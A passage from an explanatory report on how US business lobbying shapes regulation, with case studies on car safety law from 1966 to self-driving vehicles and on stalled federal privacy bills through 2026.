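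|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 percent | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| B | 30 percent | 70 percent | 50 percent |
| C | 70 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| D | 80 percent | 80 percent | 80 percent |

A researcher who drops A and D because the groups agree on them is left with B and C. The poor support C much more than B, but the two are equally likely to pass, so the poor appear to have no influence. The same calculation would make the rich appear to have none either. In this example, the method Gilens and Page used in 2014 would give the right answer, because it keeps all four proposals and considers both groups at once. Enns argues that other common methods can also mislead, but this mistake is a bigger problem for the earlier work than for the 2014 study.

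Gelman, a statistician, accepts the methodological point but doubts that it changes the political conclusion much. Enns's own results show that proposals are more likely to become law when the affluent want them more than other people do. Enns replies that lawmakers could hardly be tracking the gap between two groups' opinions, so something else must explain the pattern. They agree that we can learn little about billionaires or the owners of large companies from a survey of people at the 90th percentile.

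The claim that average citizens have no influence goes far beyond the evidence, although the affluent may well have more. Both groups often fail to get the changes they want. According to Bashir, changes favoured by at least 80 percent of middle-income Americans happened 47 percent of the time, and those with the same support among the affluent happened 52 percent of the time. The difficulty of passing anything explains far more of this inaction than the difference between the two groups does.

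### Why organised groups seem stronger in one study than another

Critics mostly did not dispute Gilens and Page's result for organised groups. That result seems to conflict with the finding from the 98 issues that the side with more lobbying resources won only about half the time. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* suggests that the studies looked at different groups. Gilens and Page recorded the positions of the most prominent groups, which can afford to lobby throughout Washington at once, while the 98 issues also involved many smaller organisations.

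The 100 businesses and business associations that spent the most on lobbying accounted for between 37 and 48 percent of all business lobbying spending from 1998 to 2012. By the end of that period, 91 percent of the top 100 in one year were still in the top 100 the next. But these figures do not show that the top spenders win more often.

A simpler explanation is that the studies measured different things. Gilens and Page looked at whether policy moved the way that more of the major groups wanted, while the other study examined whether the richer side won. A group's position could predict policy even if the group didn't outspend its opponents. It might have many members or allies in power, or it might only support proposals that were likely to pass anyway.

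Neither study is a good test of quiet politics. A pollster is unlikely to ask the public about the definition of a "data broker" in section 12 of a privacy bill, although a company may care about that clause most.

### When business is united

Mark Smith found in *American Business and Political Power* (2000) that business often loses on issues where nearly all companies want the same thing. He identified these issues from the positions of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which tries to avoid subjects that divide its members. Issues that affect almost every company, such as labour law and business taxes, also tend to be visible and to divide the parties, so unions and voters get involved. Smith found that policy on these issues depended heavily on public opinion and on who had won the last election.

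A rule that affects only one industry may not attract such opposition. Companies that lost while united might have lost by more if they had been divided, so their defeats don't show that unity weakens business.

Swiss referendums show that a united business community can also win when the public is paying attention. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes how business lost votes on immigration and executive pay but defeated an inheritance tax. Business associations argued that the tax would destroy small and medium-sized companies, and the press repeated the argument. Culpepper sees news coverage as the main way people with less money can make politicians respond to them, but companies can use it too if voters find their argument convincing.

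### How outrage becomes a law

Public anger is most likely to produce a law when a political entrepreneur is already working on the subject, a bill is ready, and a deadline discourages delay. California had all three in 2018. That March, news broke that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data about tens of millions of Facebook users. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, was already funding a campaign to put a privacy law on the state ballot. To get him to withdraw the measure, legislators had to pass their own law by 28 June.

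California legislators passed the bill with strong support from both parties. *Are We All Amazon Primed* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2019) reports that it went "from draft to law in one week." Technology companies had a reason to tolerate the bill. Blocking it would have left them facing a ballot measure that, if passed, would have been harder to change, because California's legislature usually cannot amend a law passed by voters unless that law allows it.

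A scandal can also strengthen a bill that legislators are already working on. The European Parliament was well into drafting the General Data Protection Regulation, Europe's main privacy law, when Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that American intelligence agencies were collecting data through the large technology companies. The companies had been lobbying on the draft for some time with little public notice. Newspaper coverage then rose sharply, and Culpepper and Thelen think public outrage helped make the law considerably stronger.

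Having a draft bill ready matters because public attention does not last. If public concern halves every two months, half of it will remain when a bill that takes two months to pass reaches its final vote, compared with less than 2 percent for a bill that takes a year.

Congress has no equivalent of California's ballot deadline. Its main deadline, the end of each two-year term, helps whoever wants to stop a bill. Supporters can sometimes attach their proposal to a must-pass bill. Otherwise they need an advocate who can keep the subject in the news for months, as Ralph Nader and his Senate allies did with car safety in 1966.

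### What public support can hide

People who agree on a goal may disagree about how to achieve it. In an early 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 56 percent of Americans wanted technology companies to restrict false information online even if that limited freedom of information, but only 39 percent wanted the government to do so. A politician could say that most Americans wanted action against false information and still lose that majority by proposing a law. Polls about the goal alone will therefore make inaction look more contrary to public opinion than it is.

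Lawmakers who disagree over the details can write a vague law and leave an agency to fill in the rest. This makes the law easier to pass while people are angry, but the hardest decisions come later, when few people are watching. Industry can then provide most of the input the agency receives, as it did with the derivatives rules after the financial crisis. Companies had eighteen months to ask for changes to California's privacy law before it took effect in January 2020.

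### Companies with the public on their side

Schattschneider's advice to publicise a losing fight can also work for a company, if its customers are willing to defend it. Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen call this advantage platform power and argue that some large technology companies have it. People use services such as Google, Amazon and Uber every day and would be annoyed to lose them. A politician may therefore leave such a company alone, even if no lobbyist contacts her, because she can imagine how her constituents would react.

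Older monopolies had less of this protection. Customers also depended on electricity companies, but mostly wanted the state to stop them from overcharging. In a 2018 international survey that Culpepper and Thelen cite, 74 percent of people trusted technology companies to do what was right, compared with 54 percent for financial services.

When American cities proposed rules Uber disliked, the company often drew on its customers' goodwill by adding a button to its app that let them complain to the city government. This solved much of the free-rider problem that Olson described, since objecting took a few seconds and Uber did the organising. It also let Uber decide what its users objected to. Google later used its own services to lobby Australians against a law that would make it pay for news, according to Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*.

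But people are citizens as well as consumers, and Culpepper and Thelen expect platforms to lose when an issue makes users think as citizens. In Denmark, taxi companies and unions made the argument over Uber about drivers avoiding the taxes that fund the welfare state. A union's satirical films about this received more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Privacy scandals can have a similar effect, because they remind users that they give up their data in exchange for free services. Similarly, people who use AI may still vote against a local data centre, as many Americans did in 2026.

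A company's users also need to vote where the decision is made. Airbnb has had more trouble with city governments than Uber, partly because its guests usually live somewhere else. It took its case to the European Commission, where it could claim to speak for travellers across the continent. Facebook had users in India when it spent $45 million promoting a free but limited internet service there, but the decision belonged to a telecommunications regulator. The regulator dismissed the campaign as an attempt to turn a consultation into an opinion poll and ruled against the company.

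Culpepper and Thelen developed their theory from cases like these and acknowledge that platform power is too new for a systematic test. Their theory also complicates the charge of capture. Lawmakers who leave a company alone because their constituents like its service may be representing those constituents well, at least in the short run. The case for capture is stronger when a company hides a drawback of its service from users, such as what it does with their data, and then cites their support as a reason not to regulate it.

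Culpepper and Thelen doubt that unorganised consumers can restrain these companies for long, because the anger over Snowden's revelations soon faded. They expect courts and competition authorities to be a more lasting threat, as judges and regulators have less reason than elected politicians to fear a platform's users.

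## Automobile safety: decades of delay, a law in 1966, and what followed

Public anger led the US Congress to pass a strong car safety law in 1966. But the regulator it created soon had as much reason to fear judges and irritated drivers as carmakers, and airbags were not required in new cars until the 1990s. Because the same few companies were involved throughout, while Congress, the courts and public opinion changed, this history makes it easier to separate the industry's influence from other causes of delay.

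### Blaming the driver

About 38,000 people died on American roads in 1956 and nearly 51,000 in 1966, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2017). Deaths rose because Americans drove almost 50 percent more miles in 1966 than in 1956, even though the death rate fell from 6.05 to 5.50 per 100 million miles.

The federal government regulated the safety of trains, aircraft and ships but mostly left cars to the states. The Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* describes state laws as often out of date and badly drafted. More than half of the states had no vehicle inspection law. States often took their rules for brakes and headlamps from the Society of Automotive Engineers, a professional association.

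Carmakers blamed accidents on bad drivers and bad roads. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), a history for the Federal Highway Administration, recounts how the industry supported better roads and driver training for decades while it built bigger and faster cars. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader alleged that car and insurance companies also financed the main safety organisations, including the National Safety Council, because slogans about careful driving cost less than safer cars. Nader was a fierce critic of the industry, so his account of its motives needs some caution. If he was right about the funding, officials were hearing the industry's argument from groups that seemed independent.

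The carmakers had a point about drivers, but the cause of a crash can differ from the cause of an injury. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), cite a later survey that attributed about 95 percent of crashes to driver error or road conditions and only 2.4 percent to vehicle failure. Yet a driver who looks away for a second may hit a tree in any car, and the steering column and door latch help determine whether she survives. Nader called a crashworthy car a "second line of defense" for people who make mistakes.

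Carmakers also believed that safety did not sell. Ford advertised safety features in 1956, and when the model sold poorly, the industry dropped the subject. The evidence was weaker than executives claimed, since about one in seven Ford buyers ordered seat belts, more than the company had expected. But the belief lasted, and Time's 1960s essay *Why Cars Must and Can Be Made Safer* quotes the Ford executive Lee Iacocca as saying, "Styling sells cars and safety does not." Safer door latches did not become standard until ten years after their value and feasibility were clear, according to the encyclopedia article *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*.

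Low public priority best explains federal inaction in these years. Congress passed three small safety laws between 1962 and 1964, including one on seat belts, but the industry had no serious bill to regulate car design to block. The industry had probably helped to prevent such a bill by directing attention to drivers, though its influence is hard to measure because many people would have blamed drivers anyway.

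### Ribicoff, Nader and General Motors

Abraham Ribicoff, a Democratic senator who had championed road safety as governor of Connecticut, opened hearings on 22 March 1965. His subcommittee held 11 hearings over the next year and questioned 46 witnesses. Nader, then a little-known lawyer, advised it without pay while he finished *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which came out that November. The book attacked the approach of trying to perfect drivers. It also singled out General Motors' sporty Corvair, which Nader said tended to lose grip at the rear and roll over.

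General Motors had already hired a lawyer, who hired private detectives to find something to discredit Nader. The detectives asked his friends and relatives why he was not married and whether he might be anti-Semitic, since his parents came from Lebanon. On 11 February 1966, the day after Nader testified to Ribicoff's subcommittee, two men followed him into a Senate office building and a guard became suspicious. The subcommittee's chief counsel told Ribicoff, "Senator, I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed," when he heard about the incident.

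General Motors' chief, James Roche, apologised to Nader at a televised hearing on 22 March. Roche said he had known nothing about the investigation until the press reported it, and defended the company's right to gather facts for possible lawsuits over the Corvair. Nader later sued, and his lawyers obtained a recording in which the company's lawyer told the detective that General Motors wanted something on Nader "to shut him up." The company paid him $425,000 in 1970 without admitting wrongdoing.

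The episode is a clear example of Wilson's entrepreneurial politics, except that General Motors itself did much to widen the conflict. Car safety was already on the agenda, since President Johnson had sent Congress a bill on 2 March, a week before the company admitted to the investigation.

The scandal more plausibly affected the law's strength. Johnson's bill would have let the Secretary of Commerce decide whether to set safety standards. Ribicoff wanted to make them mandatory, and the Senate Commerce Committee agreed despite the industry's opposition, according to a history from the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. Time reported in 1966 that Congress was ready to pass a much stricter law than anyone had thought possible a few months earlier. Ford's vice-president John Bugas proposed instead that a board of four car company presidents and an outside chairman supervise the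 industry's safety efforts, but Congress chose a federal regulator.

| Date in 1966 | Chamber | Text | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June | Senate | The Senate's bill | 76 to 0 |
| 17 August | House | The House's version | 371 to 0 |
| 31 August | Senate | The final compromise | Voice vote |
| 31 August | House | The final compromise | 365 to 0 |

Histories give different counts for the House vote, partly because the House voted twice. The Levin Center presents 365 to 0 as the vote on the original bill, but *89th Congress > House > Vote 320*, an entry in Voteview's database of congressional votes, shows that it was the vote on the compromise with the Senate. The earlier vote was 371 to 0, which Weingroff prints as 317 to 0, probably by transposing two digits.

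Sincere disagreement over whether to regulate cars had evidently not held Congress back, since none showed up in these votes. A week after Roche's apology, the Senate had also passed a tyre safety bill by 79 to 0, as Voteview records. The many veto points did not stop the car safety bill either, because the president and the committee chairs who controlled them wanted it to pass. The low-priority explanation predicts a quick and unanimous law after a burst of attention, but such a law also fits the view that the industry's influence had depended on a lack of attention.

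### What the industry kept

*Automotive News*, a trade paper, wrote that the law had stripped the industry of its freedom. Bugas called it "constructive legislation," and parts of the final text did suit carmakers.

The law let manufacturers certify their own cars. The government buys some cars from dealers and tests them, but it does not approve models before they go on sale. Where a federal standard existed, states could set their own only if it was identical. (The Levin Center says that states could go further, but Mashaw and Harfst describe the rule as requiring identical standards.) This preemption spared carmakers from building different cars for different states. The law also lacked the criminal penalties that safety advocates wanted, and an opinion article in Common Dreams (2016) was still calling for them.

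Congress required the first federal standards to follow the existing ones that the General Services Administration used when it bought government cars. According to Time, the carmakers' trade association had already persuaded that agency to soften its standards, so the new regulator started with rules that the industry had helped to shape.

Another provision let companies challenge a standard in court before anyone had tried to comply with it. This became a great help to the industry, but it is weak evidence of lobbying because, as Mashaw and Harfst point out, all the major health and safety laws of the period allowed such early challenges. The softened list is better evidence, because a particular group asked for that change and got it.

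### Seat belts that stopped the car

The new regulator, which became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 1970, started quickly. Its most ambitious project was Standard 208, which would have required cars to protect occupants without any action on their part. Carmakers could meet this passive restraint rule with airbags or automatic seat belts.

Ford preferred a cheaper device, championed by Iacocca, called an ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. NHTSA opposed it and had ruled that a system that forced people to act was not passive. In 1971 Ford officials met President Nixon, and after political pressure on the agency, its next proposal allowed interlocks as an option. This is among the best evidence of industry influence in this history because it connects a company's meeting with the president to a change in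 a rule.

Chrysler and other companies then challenged the standard in court. In 1972 a federal appeals court rejected most of their arguments but found that NHTSA had not described its crash-test dummies precisely enough. That decision blocked the requirement for airbags or automatic belts and left the interlock in place, so carmakers put interlocks in their 1974 models.

Drivers hated seat belt ignition interlocks. Safety advocates estimated that the devices might save 10,000 lives a year, but in October 1974 Congress banned NHTSA from requiring them or any warning buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. Congress also gave itself a veto over some future safety rules.

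None of the four explanations of inaction fits the interlock ban, because Congress acted, and quickly. Intense public attention, which had helped to create the regulator in 1966, helped to limit its powers eight years later. Culpepper's rule that business loses power as attention rises depends on the public and the industry being on opposite sides. In this case, carmakers who wanted less regulation benefited from public anger at a device that one of them had promoted.

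General Motors and the rest of the industry also tried to defeat the passive restraint rule between 1974 and 1977, according to a book abstract from NCJRS, a federal library service. In 1978 and 1979, Congress added clauses to spending bills that barred NHTSA from using the money to enforce Standard 208.

### Did courts or carmakers weaken the agency?

By the mid-1980s NHTSA was issuing far fewer new standards and overseeing large recalls of defective cars. According to the publisher's summary, *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (Mashaw and Harfst, 1990) attributes this change to what it calls legal culture, meaning the shared sense among judges, Congress and the White House of what an agency may legitimately do. It rejects industry pressure and a new idea of the public interest as causes.

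Their argument starts with NHTSA's record in court, where the agency lost six of the ten challenges to its rules decided between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a new technology would work, but the rules were supposed to force carmakers to develop technology not yet in use. Because companies could sue before complying, that evidence could not exist in time.

Recalls were much easier to defend in court. NHTSA had to show only that a safety-related part had failed more than a trivial number of times, even if it could not explain the failures or point to an accident. The number of vehicles recalled rose from about 15 million in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980. But if vehicle failures cause only a few percent of crashes, recalls cannot provide much of the safety improvement that Congress had expected from safety standards.

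The courts' role is hard to separate from the industry's, because companies or their trade associations brought all six of the cases that NHTSA lost. In a secondhand account, a safety campaigner told Congress that an industry executive had once explained the strategy to him as fighting even the minor rules so that the agency would never get to the important ones.

Even so, the courts clearly mattered. Ford and General Motors fought recalls in the same decade and lost. They had similar money and lawyers in both kinds of case, so their resources cannot explain why they did so much better when they challenged standards. Industry pressure explains why there were so many lawsuits, and legal culture helps explain which ones succeeded.

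Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told a Senate subcommittee that the courts had not caused the slowdown either (*Testimony of Cary Coglianese*, 2013). He counted the final safety rules that NHTSA and its predecessors had published.

| Period | Average number of final rules a year |
|---|---|
| 1967–1976 | 49 |
| 1973–1976, just after the main court losses | 56 |
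| 1977–1986 | 19 |

If the 1972 defeats had paralysed NHTSA, its output should have fallen in 1973, not four years later. Final rules can take years to prepare, so Coglianese also looked at proposed rules. These dipped in 1973, rose above their 1972 level in 1974, and then fell sharply after Congress banned the interlock. He suggests that NHTSA slowed because it had already covered most parts of the car, the public had lost enthusiasm, or its budget had shrunk.

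He also doubts that NHTSA turned to recalls in response to the courts. Manufacturers start many recalls themselves, and the number of defect recalls that NHTSA initiated fell just after its 1972 court losses. The agency won outright in 61 percent of the 23 court decisions on its safety rules since 1967. It took only about nine months to fix the problem behind its famous defeat over crash-test dummies.

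Mashaw and Harfst replied in 2017 that the number of rules shows little about what they require. Both sides use the same NHTSA cost study. Coglianese notes that safety standards added an average of $268 to the cost of a car in 1968–1978 and $760 in 1991–2001. Mashaw and Harfst point out that the cost rose by about $530 between the 1974 and 2001 models, and that nearly all of the increase paid for front airbags and better side-impact protection, while dozens of other rules added almost nothing to the cost.

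NHTSA's later success in court may also be a sign of caution. Companies have little reason to sue over a rule that requires only what they already do, so a regulator that stops requiring changes will lose fewer cases.

Coglianese has the better argument about timing, because the collapse in new proposals after October 1974 suggests that Congress and angry drivers mattered more than the judges who ruled in 1972. Mashaw and Harfst are more convincing about how little the later rules demanded. Neither account makes the industry the main cause, but neither rules it out as one of several. When House committee staff investigated the delays in 1976, they listed industry resistance alongside weak public support, more complicated problems, demands for economic analysis and political interference, but did not mention the courts.

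### The repeal of 1981 and the State Farm case

Under President Carter, NHTSA revived the passive restraint rule but gave carmakers several years to comply. Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, before the deadline, having promised relief for an industry that was losing sales and jobs at a record rate. He put a coal industry lobbyist, Raymond Peck, in charge of the agency, and that October it repealed the rule.

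NHTSA said it was not sure people would accept or use automatic restraints. That worry was reasonable for automatic belts, which people could detach, but much less so for airbags. The insurer State Farm and others sued. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the repeal was arbitrary, because the agency had not adequately explained it or considered requiring airbags alone.

State Farm had a large stake, since car insurers pay for many of the injuries that airbags prevent. Becker's model of competing groups fits this case well. A rich company opposed to the carmakers had a reason to sue, so the public did not have to organise a lawsuit.

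The decision protected existing rules, but it could not make NHTSA write new ones. Reagan's appointees rarely rejected a proposal outright. When engineers suggested requiring a child-resistant hook that would cost a dollar a car, Peck kept sending the idea back and asking for one that cost 97 cents. Courts cannot easily review this kind of delay because the official never makes a final decision. The agency also lost nearly a third of its professional staff, and its budget fell from $259 million in 1979 to $211 million in 1988.

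Reagan had campaigned on deregulation and voters had elected him, so this was partly a real disagreement about what government should do. The industry's troubles gave him a reason to start with cars. His administration had promised to ask Congress to change the 1966 law, but it never did and instead stopped carrying out much of the law.

### John Dingell's committee

Congress could have ordered NHTSA to act. In the nine years before 1991, the Senate passed three bills that would have done so, all without opposition, but all three died in the House. John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, chaired the House committee with jurisdiction, Energy and Commerce, from 1981 to 1995.

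Dingell did not oppose regulation in general. He wrote the Endangered Species Act, supported national health insurance and attacked Reagan for bypassing environmental and safety laws, but he treated cars differently. Ford's headquarters was in his district, two of his sons worked for the industry, and his wife had been a lobbyist for General Motors. Several members of his committee wanted stronger car safety rules, but he could keep their proposals from reaching the floor. One of them, James Scheuer, defended airbags and then lost his subcommittee chairmanship in a reorganisation.

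Mashaw and Harfst call the period from 1987 to 2002 the "Ice Age" of rulemaking. They think hostile appointees, a cautious staff and Dingell all held rulemaking back, and that fewer causes would have been enough. Industry influence and the design of Congress explain what Congress did better together than either does alone. The Senate's unopposed votes suggest that disagreement over the goal was not the obstacle there, and the bills stopped where a single ally of the industry had control.

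That influence went beyond lobbying. Lobbyists could have helped Dingell with facts and drafting, but he needed little persuading, because many of his constituents depended on the car industry for their living. He would probably have protected the industry even if Ford had never sent a lobbyist to Washington, much as U.S. Steel's importance to Gary may have kept air pollution off the city's agenda.

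His control was not complete. In 1991, while he was still chairman, Congress passed a large transport bill that ordered NHTSA to require front airbags for both driver and passenger in 95 percent of new cars by the 1997 model year and in all of them after that. The industry was resisting less by then. After State Farm, the government had reinstated the passive restraint rule with conditions, and carmakers were starting to choose airbags over automatic belts.

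Between 1991 and 2012, Congress passed eight laws ordering new vehicle safety rules. Seven of them came after Republicans took control of the House in 1995 and Dingell lost his chairmanship. Other things had also changed, including public demand for safer cars, so his loss of the chairmanship cannot explain the whole difference.

### What the delay cost

The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group that opposed Dingell, estimated in 1989 that 100,000 people would have lived if every safety measure he opposed had taken effect when first proposed. Mashaw and Harfst make a narrower claim, that thousands of people died because airbags were delayed.

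NHTSA's figures allow a rough check. The agency estimated that airbags saved about 2,500 lives in 2002, when many older cars still lacked them. A ten-year delay in introducing airbags delays every later year's savings by the same amount, so the eventual loss would be at least 25,000 lives (10 times 2,500).

That calculation assumes that airbags introduced earlier would have worked as well as later ones, which is doubtful. Airbags inflated with enough force to kill small people sitting close to them, and by 2000 NHTSA had linked them to the deaths of 158 people, including 92 children. The industry and the agency had known about this danger for years. If airbags had been introduced earlier, the problem might have been solved earlier, or a scandal over the first deaths might have led Congress to ban them as it had banned the interlock.

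Seat belts saved far more people than airbags. NHTSA estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, and it credits belts with about 330,000 of them. By its estimate, the number saved by belts rose from 800 to 6,000 a year after states began to fine people for not wearing them. If interlocks would have saved 10,000 lives a year, the 1974 ban led to as many deaths in two and a half years as a ten-year delay in airbags. The 10,000 figure came from supporters of the device, and many drivers would have disconnected their interlocks. Still, a good part of the death toll came from a ban that voters demanded and carmakers had not planned.

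Roads would have become safer even without better cars. Deaths of vehicle occupants fell from 4.61 per 100 million miles in 1960 to 1.25 in 2002. NHTSA estimated that the rate would still have fallen to 2.18 without the safety technologies it studied, so more than 70 percent of the decline had other causes.

### Requiring what carmakers already did

NHTSA began to issue major safety rules again in 2003 and completed eight over the next ten years. Mashaw and Harfst argue that these mostly required technology that carmakers had already installed, had promised to install or could easily add.

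Mashaw and Harfst's main example is electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Congress ordered a rule in 2005, and NHTSA finished one in 2007. By then carmakers had put the system in 29 percent of their 2006 models and planned to reach 71 percent by 2011. About 98 percent of existing systems met the new standard. NHTSA credited its rule with saving between 1,547 and 2,534 lives a year, assuming that carmakers would otherwise have stopped at 71 percent. Mashaw and Harfst think carmakers would have put the system in nearly every car by 2015 even without the rule.

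The rule on side-impact protection followed a similar course. Carmakers promised in December 2003 to improve their cars, NHTSA proposed a rule five months later, and Congress then ordered the agency to finish it. The final rule required somewhat more than the carmakers had promised, including protection for the chest and abdomen as well as the head.

These rules could still be useful. Carmakers usually introduce safety features on expensive models, and a rule brings them to buyers of cheaper cars sooner. In Carpenter and Moss's terms this is weak capture at most, since the public is better off with the rules than without them. It may not be capture at all, because Mashaw and Harfst attribute the agency's modest rules to its experience with judges, Congress and the White House, and an agency that has learned to avoid trouble can end up writing the rules an industry would have chosen even if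 the industry doesn't lobby for them.

Congress sometimes pushed much harder for a sympathetic cause. After a father on Long Island accidentally backed over his son, Congress ordered a rule to help drivers see behind their cars. NHTSA's 2014 rule in effect required rear cameras, at a cost of about $16 million to $26 million for each life saved, three to four times what the agency normally accepts. Few politicians wanted to vote against a measure with such a story behind it, even though the children most at risk had no lobby comparable to the industry's.

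Regulators also remembered the interlock long afterward. In 2013, NHTSA could have written a binding standard for distracting dashboard screens, but it issued voluntary guidelines instead. It said that technology was changing too fast and that drivers' attention was difficult to test. Mashaw and Harfst suspect that it also feared how drivers would react, especially to any device that disabled their phones.

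### Self-driving cars

Carmakers that had once fought federal standards began asking for federal action when states started to regulate self-driving cars. By 2016 about 24 states had considered more than 50 bills on the technology. NHTSA had again chosen guidelines over a binding standard, but under the 1966 law only a binding federal standard overrides state rules. Companies complained of a "patchwork" of state laws, yet Toyota also said it was too early for minimum performance requirements. Carmakers seemed to want protection from state rules before strict federal rules existed.

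The SELF DRIVE Act was meant to create a national framework for self-driving cars. The House passed the first version in 2017, but the Senate did not. A second version followed in 2021 and a third in 2026 (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The latest bill would set safety standards, override state laws on self-driving cars and allow vehicles without steering wheels. A House subcommittee approved it on 10 February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026).

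The autonomous vehicle industry wants Congress to act. In *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, Farrah (2026) asked senators on behalf of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association to put a comprehensive federal framework in that year's highway bill. Bloomberg Government's *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill* (2026) reports that companies were spending more on lobbying as Congress drafted the bill. In *Lawmakers want driverless vehicle rules in transportation bill*, Yurk (2025) reports that members of both parties complained that NHTSA had been too slow to write national rules.

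Real disagreement therefore better explains why the bills keep stalling. Industry pressure does not explain it, just as it did not explain the survival of the telephone tax. Unions oppose the 2026 bill, and *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*, an article on the technology news site AlgeriaTech, reports that the subcommittee split 12 to 11, largely along party lines. Members who agree that the country needs safety standards can still disagree about whether states should lose the power to set their own.

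The committee structure in Congress adds to the difficulty, because different House committees handle cars and commercial trucks. The Energy and Commerce Committee, which Dingell once chaired, approved a separate vehicle safety bill without any major provisions on self-driving cars, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The Transportation Committee included driverless trucks in its five-year highway bill, which it approved 62 to 2 in late May, according to a favorable opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *BUILD America 250 Act* (2026).

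*Congress Is Trying to Preempt State Robotruck Regulations* (2026), an article in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, attributes the truck provision to months of industry lobbying and says it would stop states from setting their own safety standards for self-driving trucks and buses. The lopsided vote is poor evidence of support for that provision, since a member who disliked it would have had to oppose $580 billion for roads, bridges and other transport. The main bill on self-driving cars was not attached to a large funding bill like this one, and in June the law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) still described the path to a comprehensive federal framework as uncertain.

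## Privacy, child safety and competition bills in Congress

Members of Congress mostly want a national law on self-driving cars but can't agree on what should happen to state laws. The same dispute has repeatedly blocked a general privacy law. Bills on child safety and on competition between technology companies have stalled too, for partly different reasons.

### The privacy bargain of 2022

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have limited companies to collecting the data they needed for a permitted purpose. People could have seen, corrected and deleted what companies held about them. Business groups and most Republicans wanted the bill to preempt state privacy laws, so that companies could follow one law instead of many. Consumer groups and most Democrats wanted a private right of action. As a compromise, the bill would have overridden most state privacy laws and, starting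 two years after it took effect, let individuals sue for their losses.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2 on 20 July 2022. The two opponents, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, were both Democrats from California. California's governor and its privacy agency also objected, and on 1 September the Speaker, Nancy Pelosi of San Francisco, said the bill offered weaker protections than California's own law. House leaders never held a floor vote. The bill might have failed in the Senate anyway, because Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak.

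Krehbiel's model of gridlock assumes one existing policy, but privacy policy differs by state. Suppose California's protection scores 70 out of 100, Virginia's scores 30, and a state with no privacy law scores 0. A federal law at 60 that overrides state laws helps everyone except Californians, who lose 10 points. A federal law at 25 makes Virginians worse off as well. Congress could satisfy California by setting a minimum and letting states go further, but companies would still have to follow many different laws, and business would lose its main reason to support the bill.

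California's objection is good evidence of real disagreement, because Pelosi was defending a state law that large technology companies would have been glad to see overridden. But the bill's failure also spared those companies the lawsuits it would have allowed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill over those lawsuits and got the result it wanted, even though California's leaders blocked the vote for other reasons.

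Companies have good reason to fear private lawsuits. A 2008 Illinois law lets a person sue for $1,000 if a company negligently collects their fingerprint or face scan without consent. A company that scanned a million residents could owe $1 billion. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. Public enforcement can also be expensive. Meta, Facebook's owner, agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion under a similar law that only the state's attorney general can enforce. But an attorney general has limited staff and has to choose a few cases, while private lawyers can bring as many as they think will pay.

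### Two later attempts at a privacy law

In April 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, announced a new bill, the American Privacy Rights Act. It would have given people a stronger right to sue while still overriding most state laws. A June draft dropped the protections against discriminatory uses of data, apparently to win over conservatives. Civil rights groups then withdrew their support, and House Republican leaders still opposed the bill. On 27 June McMorris Rodgers cancelled the committee's drafting session minutes before its scheduled start.

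The bill's opponents had incompatible demands. Advertising groups and other businesses also fought it, and their arguments about lawsuits probably influenced Republican leaders. But those leaders had long distrusted private lawsuits against companies, and the civil rights groups had no commercial reason to abandon the bill. Even without lobbying, its sponsors would have struggled to find a text that both Republican leaders and civil rights groups could accept.

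House Republicans wrote the next proposal, the SECURE Data Act, without Democrats. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that members of both parties agree the bill is friendly to business but disagree about whether that is good. People could delete their data and opt out of its sale or its use for targeted advertising, but they could not sue. The bill would override every state law related to its provisions.

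| | 2022 bill | 2024 bill | SECURE Data Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State laws** | Overrides most | Overrides most | Overrides all related laws |
| **Individuals can sue** | Yes, after two years | Yes, more broadly | No |
| **Progress** | Approved by the full committee, 53 to 2 | Full committee session cancelled | Subcommittee hearing on 3 June 2026 |

Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat and a sponsor of the 2022 bill, told the June hearing that the SECURE Data Act would stop Maryland from banning the sale of its residents' sensitive data. Californians would lose a service that lets them delete their information in one step from all data brokers, which are companies that trade in personal data. Two Republicans had different doubts. Kat Cammack of Florida thought companies should have to ask before sharing people's data, and Cliff Bentz of Oregon admitted that he often scrolls through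 privacy policies and clicks "yes".

Business groups want the SECURE Data Act, which would preempt state laws without allowing private lawsuits, so it is a useful test of the theory that technology bills fail because the industry opposes them. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, and the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce both supported a national standard at the hearing. Republicans control both chambers, but the bill would need some Democratic votes under the Senate's rules, and it will expire if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

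Nobody can say how much companies spent on lobbying over any of these privacy bills, because the official filings don't divide a company's total by subject.

### Two versions of child safety

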